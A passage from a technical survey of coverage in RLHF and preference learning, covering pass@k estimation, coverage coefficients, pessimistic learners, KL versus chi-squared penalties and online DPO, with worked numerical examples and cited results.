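Estimating p as c/n and computing 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.672 here, but this method gives results that are too low on average. The value of c/n varies from sample to sample, and 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more slowly as p grows, so an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. If p is 0.2, this method averages 0.594 over repeated samples of ten, while the estimator averages the correct value, 0.672.

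Sampling settings also change the result. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Using a temperature other than 1 or discarding unlikely tokens produces a different distribution from π_ref. A practitioner who wants to know what the labelled data will contain should therefore measure with the same settings that will generate it.

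Pass@k also does not measure variety among correct responses. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on school mathematics in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions. Pass@32 was 0.969 with reinforcement learning and 0.972 with fine-tuning, but the share of distinct three-word sequences among correct solutions was 0.436 and 0.512 respectively. This matters for preference learning because annotators often prefer one correct answer to another, and pass@k does not show whether the preferred kind is common.

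### Averages and zero counts

Average pass@k can be high even when some prompts have almost no coverage. If the success rate p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, average pass@k is k/(k + 1), or about 99% at k = 100. But the average of 1/p is infinite because of the prompts with p close to zero.

Real problem sets can have such a tail. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrank exponentially with k, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate within k attempts shrank only as a power of k. They attribute the difference to a few problems with extremely low success rates, which dominate the average once the model has solved the rest. They prove that a power law k^(−b) appears when the density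 of single-attempt success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. If b is 1 or less, such a density also makes the average of 1/p infinite.

If no sampled response to a prompt succeeds, the true success rate p is still uncertain. The chance of seeing no successes in n samples is (1 − p)^n, which is above 5% when p is below about 3/n. After 100 failures, p could still be 3%, in which case a success would take about 33 draws on average, or it could be one in a billion. Counting the prompts with no successes can also be misleading. If each of 1,000 prompts has p = 0.02, all are equally well covered, but about 75 of them will show no success in 128 samples.

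Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to the success rates of all problems, matching the share of problems with no observed success. On synthetic data, this method recovered the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual curve fit. The method gives a reasonable forecast for the prompt set as a whole, but the shape of the fitted curve below 1/n is an assumption, and the fit can't identify which unsolved prompts are hopeless.

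### Why low cross-entropy is not enough

Pretraining already provides an easily computed measurement, the cross-entropy on held-out text. Cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y|x), and perplexity is its exponential, usually computed per token. If the text came from a distribution π_D, cross-entropy equals KL(π_D ‖ π_ref) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. A lower cross-entropy therefore means a smaller average of log(π_D/π_ref), but coverage depends on how often π_D/π_ref is very large.

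Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile:

Cov_N = P_{y~π_D}[ π_D(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≥ N ],

the share of π_D's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare. They prove that best-of-N with a number of samples of order N falls short of a comparison policy by roughly the value of this profile, with that policy in place of π_D.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose 90% of good training responses are of type A and 10% are of type B. One model gives every such response half its proper probability and puts the rest on nonsense. Its KL divergence is log 2, about 0.69, and it produces a type B response once in 20 draws on average. A second model fits type A well but makes type B responses 500 times too rare. Its divergence is lower, about 0.53, but it produces a type B response only once in 5,000 draws. If the downstream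 task needs type B, the second model therefore takes 250 times as many draws to produce a good response, despite its lower divergence.

Chen and colleagues produced this effect in trained networks. They trained small transformers to write out paths through graphs, using an uneven mixture of two graph classes that the models couldn't fit perfectly. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then worsened, as the models got better on the common class and worse on the rare one. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was therefore not the best one for repeated sampling.

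The paper proves a link from loss to coverage: Cov_N ≤ KL/log(N/e) for N ≥ e. The KL divergence is for whole responses, so it usually grows with length. At 0.01 per token, it reaches 10 for a 1,000-token response, and the bound then guarantees that at most a tenth of responses are underweighted only if N is at least about 10^44.

A model can also have high cross-entropy and still have good coverage. If it never saw some rare response and gives it probability zero, its divergence is infinite, but the uncovered share is only that response's small probability. The paper's main theorem builds on this observation to show that next-token training can achieve good coverage even where cross-entropy is very large, which is a good reason to expect useful coverage from pretrained models. But the theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, and it covers only responses typical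 of the training text. It therefore gives reason to expect good coverage on a new task only if that text contains good answers to the task reasonably often.

Later work supports using large-k pass@k rather than loss to choose a starting point. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with *The Coverage Principle*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model while skipping examples it had already learned well. On one set of programming problems, the resulting model scored 51.4% at pass@1 and 78.8% at pass@16, compared with 53.0% and 74.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After both models received the same reinforcement learning, the TailSFT model had the higher pass@1, at 73.5% compared with 69.6%. The starting model with higher coverage scored higher in all five such tests, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a similar pattern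 in robot control, where large-k pass@k better predicted later performance among checkpoints with similar pass@1. Both papers trained on rewards for success at a task, so they are only indirect evidence about learning from preference comparisons.

Someone choosing between reference models can also compare them without rewards, using Chen and colleagues' tournament on held-out responses. For each model, the tournament counts how often each rival gives a response at least N times as much probability as that model does. It then selects the model whose largest count is smallest. This ranks the models but can't show that any of them has good coverage, because a response that all of them make equally rare never adds to a count.

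The probability of one known good response is a poor substitute for sampling. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 2 × 10^−10, even if the model writes an equally good answer in different words half the time.

### When there are only comparisons

Without a verifier, nobody knows the highest available reward, and comparing sampled responses with each other can't show whether the samples missed a better kind of response. Practitioners can instead choose a fixed benchmark response for each prompt, perhaps written by an expert or a stronger model, and estimate how often the reference policy matches or beats it.

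One label per response is not enough to measure how often the reference model produces good responses. Suppose every sampled response has a reward 0.5 below the benchmark's. Under Bradley-Terry, each still wins 38% of its comparisons, so the chance of at least one win in ten draws is 99%. Counting each win as a success would make pass@10 look nearly perfect even though no response is as good as the benchmark. Repeated labels on the same response fix this, but estimating one win rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 labels.

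A reward model is cheaper but brings its own errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse best-of-N when a learned reward model chooses the winner. Let δ be the model's root-mean-square error on responses from π_ref, and let C̄ be the average density ratio for a comparison policy. For large enough N, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

R_max · C̄ · log(R_max/δ)/N + √N · δ.

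The first term falls with N because a good response becomes more likely to appear. The second rises because more draws also include more of the rare responses that the reward model overrates. At δ = 0.01 and N = 8,192, the second term is about 0.9, nearly the whole range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The paper also proves that performance on some problems does get worse in this way as N grows.

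In the paper's experiments, the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, generated 8,192 responses to each school mathematics question. Choosing among them with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, while choosing with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 13.1%. Since the reference model was the same, the difference came from how well the scorers recognised correct answers. A high top score in a large sample is therefore evidence of coverage only after annotators have compared the top-scoring responses with ordinary ones.

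### Checking a reference model

The first step is to sample from the exact checkpoint that will supply the responses, on prompts like those in use. The number of samples needed depends on the smallest success rate that matters. Ruling out rates above 1% on prompts with no successes takes about 300 responses per prompt. If that is too many to generate, an alternative is to draw 32 for every prompt and use the remaining samples on prompts with one success or none.

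The prompt template should also match the one used for data collection. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pretrained models with and without a simple system prompt and a less strict format for tool calls. On a benchmark of multi-step function calling, these changes raised average pass@32 from 15% to 49% without changing the models' weights.

The next step is to score the responses. If you have a verifier, reading some of the responses it accepts helps catch those that reached the right final answer by luck. A verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of bad responses has a 63% chance of accepting at least one out of 100 bad responses. Without a verifier, you can shortlist responses with a reward model and use the comparison labels on those it ranks highest.

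The next step is to sort the prompts by success rate and inspect the worst ones. Some will have scored low by chance, so it helps to draw fresh responses for them. Reading the responses also helps distinguish a missing skill from a formatting error or a faulty test, which need different remedies. If someone has already trained another model from the same base, sampling that model helps too. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) held out training runs one at a time and tried to predict which problems each would improve. On its two base models, the gains of a single existing checkpoint correlated with those of the held-out run at 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for a combination of signals available before training. Low success under the reference policy is therefore only a rough guide to which prompts will stay hard.

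Finally, estimate feature covariance, to see whether labels on common responses could provide information about rare good ones. Take a feature vector φ(y) for each sampled response, for example the activations that feed the reward model's last layer. Subtract the average for its prompt, and compute the covariance matrix V of the results. For a good response y⁺ from some other source, let v be φ(y⁺) minus the reference average for that prompt, and compute

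vᵀ V⁻¹ v.

This is the comparison version of D² for rewards that are linear in the features, the setting that Foster and colleagues analyse. In the two-response case at β = 0.02, with a feature that is 1 for the better response and 0 for the worse, it is about 517, which shows the problem that cannot be seen from Kim and colleagues' coefficient. A small value is reassuring only if the true reward is close to linear in the features. The estimate also needs many more samples than features. With 4,096 features and 128 responses to one prompt, V has no inverse, so the practitioner must first pool responses across prompts or reduce the number of features.

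### Recent measurements

The table gives recent results for pretrained models and for a model after ordinary fine-tuning, which is closer to a typical reference policy. The last column gives the pass@k implied by the measured pass@1 if every problem were equally hard.

| Model | Task | pass@1 | pass@k | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pretrained models, average (Oh and colleagues) | BFCL, function calling | 15.6% | 49.1% (k = 32) | 99.6% |
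| The same eight | WebShop, online shopping | 9.7% | 49.2% (k = 32) | 96% |
| The same eight | ACEBench, tool use | 42.6% | 87.7% (k = 32) | over 99.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B, fine-tuned on mathematics (Malladi and colleagues) | AIME 2022–2025, competition mathematics | 3.7% | 15.2% (k = 16) | 45% |
| The same model | MATH-500, hardest level | 24.8% | 66.4% (k = 16) | 99% |
| OLMo-3 7B, fine-tuned on code | LiveCodeBench, programming | 12.2% | 34.6% (k = 16) | 88% |

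Measured pass@k is far below the last column in every row because successes are concentrated on some problems, while others have very low success rates. In the first three rows, differences between the eight models add to the gap.

In the largest sample for a single model, Oh and colleagues ran the pretrained Gemma-4-31B model 128 times on each WebShop task. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once and none of them every time. It never solved the other 12.4%, but 128 failures on a task are compatible with a success rate as high as 2.3%. The post-trained version of the same model never solved 44.0% of the tasks, so a measurement on the pretrained model can't replace one on the checkpoint that will serve as π_ref.

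## Deciding whether a fixed set of comparisons is enough

If a practitioner labels only one batch of pairs from the reference policy, annotators never wait for a training run, but there are no later labels to correct mistakes. Whether one batch is enough depends on the coverage coefficient C and on how the training method treats responses with few or no labels.

### How training goes wrong outside the data

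If a response has no labels and resembles no labelled response, its estimated reward is arbitrary. A lookup table gives it a default value, and a neural reward model gives it whatever the network happens to compute. Some of these estimates will be too high, and training makes those responses more likely.

A few labels can be worse than none. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives an example, simplified here to a single step. For one prompt, the reference policy produces a common response half the time, and 1,000 rare responses share the other half equally. A noisy annotator passes the common response 75% of the time and each rare one 50% of the time. If the annotator labels 1,000 samples, the common response gets about 500 labels, with an average near 0.75. Each rare response gets 0.5 labels on average, and about 17% of the rare responses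 get only passes, so their average is 1.

With β = 0.05, a learner that treats these averages as accurate multiplies the odds of each perfect-looking response against the common one by exp(0.25/0.05), or about 148. The perfect-looking responses end up with 96% of the policy's probability, although the annotator would pass them only half the time. The learned policy's penalised value is about 0.40, compared with 0.716 for the target policy and 0.625 for the reference policy, so training has made the model worse.

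Coverage of the target is excellent in this example. The target puts nearly all its probability on the common response, about twice what the reference gives it, so C is about 2. More labels would eventually show which responses were merely lucky, but a language model has practically endless rare responses that could replace them. Liu lets the number of rare actions grow with the dataset and proves that the expected loss at small β stays above a fixed fraction of the largest possible reward.

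### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner subtracts an allowance for error from each estimate before it optimises. In the version that Ji and colleagues analyse, a response with N labels loses

b = √(4·log(2SA/δ)/N),

where S and A are the numbers of prompts and responses. The allowance is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no adjusted estimate exceeds the true reward. With δ = 0.05, the common response in the example drops from 0.75 to 0.46, while a rare response with a single pass drops from 1 to −5.5. The policy now puts nearly all its weight on the common response, and its value is within 0.001 of the target's.

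This also changes which policies the data must cover. The earlier bound on the loss, (1/β)·E[Δ²] with Δ = r̂ − r, averages over an unknown policy in between the learned one and the target, so the data must cover every candidate. Zhao and colleagues remove this requirement with a short argument. Let π_γ be the best policy for the reward r + γΔ, so that γ = 0 gives the target and γ = 1 gives the learned policy. As γ rises, the average squared error changes at the rate

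(1/β) · ( E[Δ³] − E[Δ²]·E[Δ] ),

with averages over π_γ. The bracket is the covariance of Δ² and Δ. When Δ is never positive, a larger Δ always comes with a smaller Δ², so the covariance can't be positive. Raising γ takes weight away from the responses with the largest errors, and the average squared error is therefore highest at the target itself. This gives

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_π*[Δ²],

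and the data only have to cover the target. If some estimates were too high, raising γ would shift weight towards those errors, and the argument would fail.

Pessimism doesn't help the learner find better responses. If the dataset contains an excellent response with only two labels, a pessimistic learner will usually ignore it. Pessimism is also hard to apply exactly to a language model, because the allowance requires an error estimate for every response. For rewards that are linear in features, the allowance is proportional to √(vᵀV⁻¹v/n), with v and V as in the check on the reference model. For neural networks, practitioners rely on approximations such as the disagreement among several reward models, and the theorems don't cover these.

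### How many labels the bounds require

The table compares guarantees for the KL-penalised objective when rewards lie between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants and most logarithms. The term log N measures the size of the class of candidate reward functions.

| Learner | Labels needed | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (Song and colleagues) | C²/ε², with the all-policy C | every policy |
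| Reward model, then reinforcement learning (Song and colleagues) | C²/ε², with a local C | every policy within a KL divergence of about 2/β |
| Fitted reward without pessimism (the 2024 analysis by Zhao, Ye and colleagues) | D²·log N/(β·ε) | every response, through the reward class |
| Pessimistic fitted reward (Zhao and colleagues) | D²·log N/(β·ε), with D² averaged over the target | the target |
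| Pessimistic lookup table (Ji and colleagues) | S·A·C/(β·ε), or S·A·C/ε² if ε exceeds β | the target |

The 1/ε rates depend on the curvature of the KL penalty. All the guarantees assume that the true reward belongs to the learner's class, and the comparison versions also assume the Bradley-Terry model. If that last assumption is dropped and preferences can be arbitrary, for example when annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that covering a single policy is not enough.

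For C = 20, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the leading term is

C/(β·ε) = 20/(0.1 × 0.01) = 20,000 labels.

The older forms, C/ε² and C²/ε², give 200,000 and 4 million labels. In Ji and colleagues' result, the error falls as 1/√n until the number of labels n reaches about S·A·C/β², and at the faster rate of 1/n after that. Without the factor S·A, the change comes at 2,000 labels in this example.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, when ε is small, any algorithm needs at least on the order of C·log N·min{1/(β·ε), 1/ε²} labels on some problem with coefficient at most C. A case with two responses shows where the factor C comes from. Suppose π_ref produces the rare response 2.5% of the time, and its reward is higher than the common one's by 0.1·log 39, about 0.37. At β = 0.1 the target gives each response a probability of 0.5, so C is 0.5/0.025 = 20. The best policy when the rare response's reward is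 slightly above that value differs from the best policy when it is slightly below, so the algorithm has to distinguish the two cases.

Very few comparisons help with this. Among 20,000 pairs drawn from π_ref, only about 975 contain one response of each kind, and the rest compare a response with a copy of itself. The 975 useful labels fix the reward difference with a standard error of about 0.065. An error of Δ in that difference costs roughly Δ²/(8β), so the average loss is about 0.005. Reaching 0.01 would take about 10,600 comparisons, roughly half the leading term. If the rare response were half as common, C would double, half as many pairs would be useful, and the learner would need about twice the labels. (The theorem itself covers values of C up to exp(1/(4β)), about 12 at this β, but the arithmetic here doesn't depend on that limit.)

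When β is very small, even a slight misjudgement makes the policy switch almost entirely to the wrong response. The loss is then proportional to Δ instead of Δ²/β, and the requirement becomes C/ε².

One uncertain response can't account for the factor A in the bound for lookup tables, so Ji and colleagues use many responses, each with a reward slightly above or below 1/2. When β is large, the target gives weight to all of them. Each has only about n/A labels, so the learner misjudges a constant share of them, and the losses add up. When β is small, Ji and colleagues make a third of the responses equally good and the rest slightly worse. The KL-penalised target spreads its weight over all the good ones, which keeps C at 3 under a uniform reference policy however many responses there are. The learner still can't reliably tell the better responses from the worse ones until n is well above A.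 These examples give the matching lower bound for lookup tables. For richer reward classes, a gap remains between the upper bound, which uses D², and the lower bound, which uses C.

### Tasks with random steps

When a model only writes text, each token extends the text so far, but when it calls tools or talks to a user, the next step is partly random. Liu studies this setting with K combinations of situation and action, an effective length of H steps and a reward of at most 1 per step. On some problems, any method needs on the order of K·C·H³/(ε·max{ε, β}) samples. The dependence on C is the same as before, with an extra factor of H³ for the length of the task.

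With random steps, the target can make some sequences of events far more than exp(H/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. Liu proves that the reference data still cover the target to some degree. If an event has probability p under the target, its reference probability is at least

exp(−2.75·H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β).

A pessimistic learner can therefore succeed without a separate coverage assumption, and for β ≥ 1.4H the number of samples it needs grows only as a power of 1/ε. But the exponent is 1 + 6H/β, so the learner can still need many samples. At β = 6H, an event with a 10% chance under the target has a reference probability of at least 0.6%. At β = H, the guaranteed minimum for the same event is about 6 in a billion.

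Total reward here can reach about H, so H/β corresponds to 1/β in the earlier examples. A typical β of 0.1 would give an exponent of 61, which makes the guarantee useless. Some growth in the exponent is unavoidable, because Liu also proves a lower bound for β ≥ H whose exponent grows with H/β, though much more slowly. Liu notes that large constants make the upper bounds uninformative at the sample sizes in the paper's simulations. The theorem is mainly evidence that a strong penalty can in principle replace a coverage assumption.

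### Whether the KL penalty is protection enough

When β is large, the penalty handles poor coverage by itself, because the reference policy produced the data and the penalty keeps the learned policy near it. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ceiling of exp(1/β) on the density ratio also holds for the learned policy. Wu and colleagues (2025), cited by Ji and colleagues, use this bound to prove that a learner without pessimism needs at most about exp(1/β)·log N/(β·ε) labels. The exponential factor is 2.7 at β = 1 but 22,000 at β = 0.1.

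At the usual values of β, the penalty prevents some failures but not others. A nonsense response with a reference probability of 10^−100 stays negligible even after a 22,000-fold increase. The lucky responses in Liu's example were rare but plausible, and a 148-fold increase in their odds was enough to ruin the policy. Song and colleagues had conjectured that covering only the target is not enough for ordinary RLHF, because the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. Liu's example confirms this for numerical rewards, but it remains a conjecture for comparisons.

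DPO doesn't even guarantee the limit of exp(1/β), because its loss has no term for responses outside the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives two sensible responses probability 50% each, and a nonsense response 10^−100. If training lowers the probabilities of both sensible responses by the same factor, the loss doesn't change, but the nonsense response gains the probability they lose. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the implicit rewards are nearly correct on the data. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the implicit rewards of both sensible responses is enough to move 9.5% of the probability to the nonsense response. The KL penalty on that policy would be about 2.2, more than twice the range of rewards. If the reference policy gave the nonsense response zero probability, the penalty would be infinite.

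The two-stage method, which Song and colleagues call online RLHF, avoids this failure. It measures the KL divergence on fresh responses from the policy, so the measured penalty rises when the policy gives more probability to nonsense. If rewards are at most R in size, the policy's divergence from the reference can't exceed 2R/β. The two-stage method therefore needs coverage only for policies within that distance, while DPO needs it for every policy.

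The counterexample proves that the DPO loss permits the failure, but not that training will produce it. Song and colleagues tested the problem in practice with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds to DPO a KL term measured on fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO lowered the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. The same pattern held for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, where the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Part of DPO's disadvantage can therefore be removed without new labels. However, the unlabelled samples only help detect where the policy has drifted, and can't correct a wrong reward for a plausible response.

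### Changing the penalty

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. Up to constants, the objective becomes

E_π[r] − β · E_π[π/π_ref].

The new penalty is the average-ratio form of the coverage coefficient, C_π. Using it builds pessimism into the objective. If the reward estimate has a root-mean-square error of e on the reference data, its average error under π is at most √C_π · e. For any β, this is no larger than β·C_π/2 + e²/(2β). The penalty β·C_π is therefore larger than the part of the possible overestimate that depends on π, and the learner doesn't have to estimate an error for each response.

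χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. It also clips extreme values. It keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the step that turns a reward into a policy. With a well-chosen β, χPO comes within ε of the average reward of any policy π after about C_π/ε² comparisons, multiplied by the log of the size of the policy class and a factor exponential in the reward range. The bound scales as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε because it applies to reward without a penalty.

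Choosing β well requires knowing C_π, which depends on the policy the learner hopes to match. The default setting increases the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee by a factor of C_π. Huang and colleagues also prove that a popular alternative, adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, doesn't give the same guarantee for general policy classes.

If performance is measured by a chi-squared-penalised objective, about log N/(β·ε) labels are enough regardless of the coverage coefficient, even without pessimism. Zhao and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence whose function f is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive constant. KL doesn't meet this condition, because the curvature of z·log z goes to zero as z grows.

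The difference lies in how much an error in the estimated reward changes the policy. Under KL, raising the estimated reward of an unlikely response by a small amount d changes its probability by about π(y|x)·d/β, so the effect grows as the policy gives that response more probability. Under chi-squared, the change is at most π_ref(y|x)·d/β. An error on a response that is rare in the data can therefore have only a small effect on the policy, and the loss depends on the squared error under π_ref, which the data control directly. In simulated bandits, Zhao and colleagues found that poorer coverage increased the loss under KL but hardly affected it under chi-squared once there was enough data.

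Chi-squared learners aim at a more cautious target than KL-regularised learners do, and they don't necessarily discover good responses that the data lack. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the χPO target can increase a response's probability by at most a factor on the order of 1 + R_max/β. At R_max = 1 and β = 0.02, this is 51, compared with the KL ceiling of 5 × 10^21.

In Xie and colleagues' two-response case with β = 0.02, the χPO target gives the better response only 4.4% of the weight, whereas the KL target gives it almost all. Raising that weight to 90% would require lowering β to about 0.001, which multiplies the bound log N/(β·ε) by 19. Most of the coverage problem therefore becomes a problem of choosing β. The chi-squared penalty is a good choice when the aim is to avoid making the model worse, but a poor one when most of the possible gain comes from responses that the reference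 policy rarely writes.

Another option is to reverse the arguments of the KL divergence. The forward-KL penalty, β·KL(π_ref ‖ π), is large when the policy stops producing responses that the reference policy produces. It penalises new responses much less, and stays finite even for responses that π_ref never produces. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gave a 1/ε² bound under a local version of all-policy coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, improved this to about S·A·C²/(β·ε) for a pessimistic learner whose data cover only the target policy.

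Their lower bound is S·A/(β·ε), which doesn't include C, so nobody yet knows how strongly coverage matters under this penalty. In the two-response case at β = 0.02, the forward-KL target gives the better response 96% of the weight, and C is 497 instead of 518, so switching to forward KL makes that response hardly any easier to cover.

### When to stop after one batch

The success rate measured on the reference policy gives a first estimate of how many comparisons are needed. If a share p of its responses have rewards within β of the best, C is at most e/p, so the leading term is at most e/(p·β·ε). With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 27,000 comparisons at p = 10% and 2.7 million at p = 0.1%. One batch is reasonable if the budget is several times the estimate, the prompts match those in use, and either the training method is pessimistic or the penalty is strong. The budget needs this margin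 because the estimate leaves out constants and the size of the reward class. If the estimate is far above the budget, a fixed batch can still work when labels on common responses determine the rewards of rare ones through shared features, but this relies on the reward model extrapolating correctly.

After training, log π̂(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) shows how much the result depends on such extrapolation. Suppose half of the new policy's responses have a ratio π̂/π_ref above W. Their total probability under π_ref is below 0.5/W, so a dataset of n pairs sampled from π_ref contains fewer than n/W of them on average. With 20,000 pairs and log W = 10, the expected number is below one. Song and colleagues measured average log-ratios between 27 and 69 in their summarisation runs, so many of those outputs were probably of kinds that no sample of practical size from π_ref would contain. HyPO's higher win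 rate shows that extrapolation can still succeed, but we can't confirm that it has from the comparisons alone.

During DPO training, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often fall together. Probability is then moving to responses outside the dataset, which may be better or worse. Song and colleagues give an example in which the features of three responses lie on a line and the data contain only the first two. If annotators prefer the second to the first, a linear model raises the probability of the third, which is correct if reward keeps increasing along the line. Without that structure, the same fall could mean that probability is moving to nonsense. Reading samples from the new policy usually shows whether the responses gaining probability are better or worse.

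The most direct check is to collect a small set of new labels comparing the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's, and see whether the win rate matches the reward model's prediction. With 400 comparisons the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a measured win rate of 60% against a predicted 75% is clear evidence that training has exploited overestimates. If reward models trained on different parts of the data disagree strongly about the trained policy's responses, that suggests the same problem. A flat learning curve is weaker evidence that the dataset is large enough, because a random half of it and the whole of it will usually miss the same rare responses.

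If these checks fail, collecting more pairs from the reference policy will help only as fast as the missing responses appear in them. Labelling the trained policy's own responses corrects its overestimates directly. Kim and colleagues show that resampling during training can also improve coverage when each batch is large enough.

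## Deciding whether sampling from the model in training is enough

Cheap AI annotators let a practitioner label the current policy's outputs after every update. According to one theorem, this kind of passive sampling can take exponentially many rounds to learn anything, while according to others it converges quickly with no exploration. These results are compatible because the penalty for poor coverage appears in a different place in each.

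### How online DPO can stay at the reference policy

Online DPO starts from π_ref with an empty dataset and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses to it from the current policy.
2. Ask the annotator which is better, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
3. Minimise the DPO loss over the whole dataset, still measuring the log-ratios against the original π_ref. The result is the policy for the next round.

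A variant called iterative DPO labels a large batch from each policy and updates less often. Neither version has a term that favours unfamiliar responses.

In the two-response case, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, π_ref produces the better response with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)). Suppose both samples in a round are the worse response, y. The loss on that pair is

−log σ( β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] ) = −log σ(0) = log 2,

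whatever the policy π is. The gradient is zero, so gradient training leaves the policy at π_ref, and the next round samples from the same distribution as before. After T rounds the learner has drawn 2T responses, and the chance that none of them is the better one is (1 − p)^(2T). At T = 1/(2p), which equals ½·exp(1/(8β)), this chance is (1 − p)^(1/p).

The theorem of Xie and colleagues covers values of β below about 0.087, and for these values this probability is between 0.32 and 0.37. So about a third of the time, every policy up to that round is still the reference policy, whose value is more than 1/8 below the target's. The number of rounds is about 6 at β = 0.05, 259 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

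Each round here uses one labelled pair. A real project can easily afford 259 pairs, but 134,000 would be expensive. Learning is slow because the better response is rare, and the number of pairs depends on β only because the example makes p depend on β. Xie and colleagues note that the same argument applies to iterative DPO and to DPO on fixed data.

The first informative pair, one that contains both responses, can also make the policy worse, because the annotator prefers the worse response 38% of the time. Suppose the policy class limits implicit rewards to between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss exactly on one misleading label puts the implicit reward of the better response 1 below that of the worse one, which multiplies the better response's odds by exp(−1/β). At β = 0.02, the policy then produces it about once in 3 × 10^24 draws, so the learner will almost certainly never get another label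 to correct the mistake. A few small gradient steps would lower the odds less.

A large batch protects against this. At β = 0.02, the updated policy gives the better response more than half of the weight only if its estimated reward advantage exceeds β·log((1 − p)/p), or 0.125. To reach that, the better response must win more than 53% of the mixed pairs, and its true win rate is 62%. For a 95% chance of clearing that threshold, the batch needs about 76 mixed pairs, which requires sampling about 20,000 pairs from π_ref.

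### How one batch improves the next

Once a batch contains enough informative pairs, training on it moves the policy closer to the target. The policy's responses then cover the target better, so each label in the next batch provides more information. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

Suppose a prompt has ten possible responses. The reference policy produces one of them 99.82% of the time and each of the other nine 0.02% of the time, while the target policy produces all ten equally often. The coverage coefficient is 500. Only 0.36% of pairs from the reference policy contain two different responses, and the rest give no information. If the first batch brings the policy close to the target, about 90% of pairs in the second batch contain two different responses, which is 250 times as many.

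The general analysis uses the same policies as the feature-covariance coefficient, π_ref·exp(θ·φ), and measures error as the distance between the learned θ and the target's. Let C(r) be the worst feature-covariance coefficient of any policy within distance r of the target. If a policy at distance r supplies n labelled pairs, DPO on those pairs gives, with high probability, a new policy at a distance r′ that satisfies

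r′² ≤ A·C(r)/n,

where A collects all the other factors. Kim and colleagues also show that C(r) is at most exp(2r). Setting A to 1 and C(r) to exp(2r) gives the following sequence for batches of 500 pairs.

| Batch | Distance of the sampling policy from the target | Its coverage coefficient | Distance after training on the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.12 |
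| 3 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

The total is 1,500 pairs, which agrees with the approximate formula C·ln(1/ε) for C = 500 and ε = 0.05. With fixed data, the coefficient stays at 500, so reaching the same distance takes C/ε², or 200,000 pairs.

No algorithm that learns from fixed data can avoid this dependence on C on every problem. Kim and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from n pairs sampled from π_ref, there is a problem on which the learned policy's KL divergence from the target is at least of order C/n, once n is large enough. Their hard problems resemble the ten-response example, in that the target is nearly uniform and the reference policy makes most of the responses rare.

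The shorthand C·ln(1/ε) leaves out a term that matters at high precision. If R is the largest possible distance between the reference policy and the target, and β is about 1/R, the full bound is on the order of max(R²/ε², C·ln(R/ε)). With R = 3.1 and ε = 0.05, R²/ε² is about 3,900, which already exceeds the 1,500 in the illustration. For small ε, the number of labels therefore still grows as 1/ε², but coverage no longer multiplies that growth.

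The ε in these formulas is a distance between parameters. The KL divergence between the learned policy and the target is at most ε², so the loss in J_β is at most β·ε². At β = 0.1, for example, a distance of 0.05 lowers J_β by at most 0.00025. A rate of 1/ε² in parameter distance therefore corresponds to a rate of 1/(loss in J_β), as in the earlier bounds for fixed data.

The factor A is also far from 1. In Euclidean distance it is 52·exp(4βR)·d/(λ·β²), times a logarithm, where d is the number of features and λ is the smallest variance of the target's features in any direction. When βR = 1, 52·exp(4βR) is about 2,800. The theorem shows how the requirement scales, but it is not suitable for choosing a batch size.

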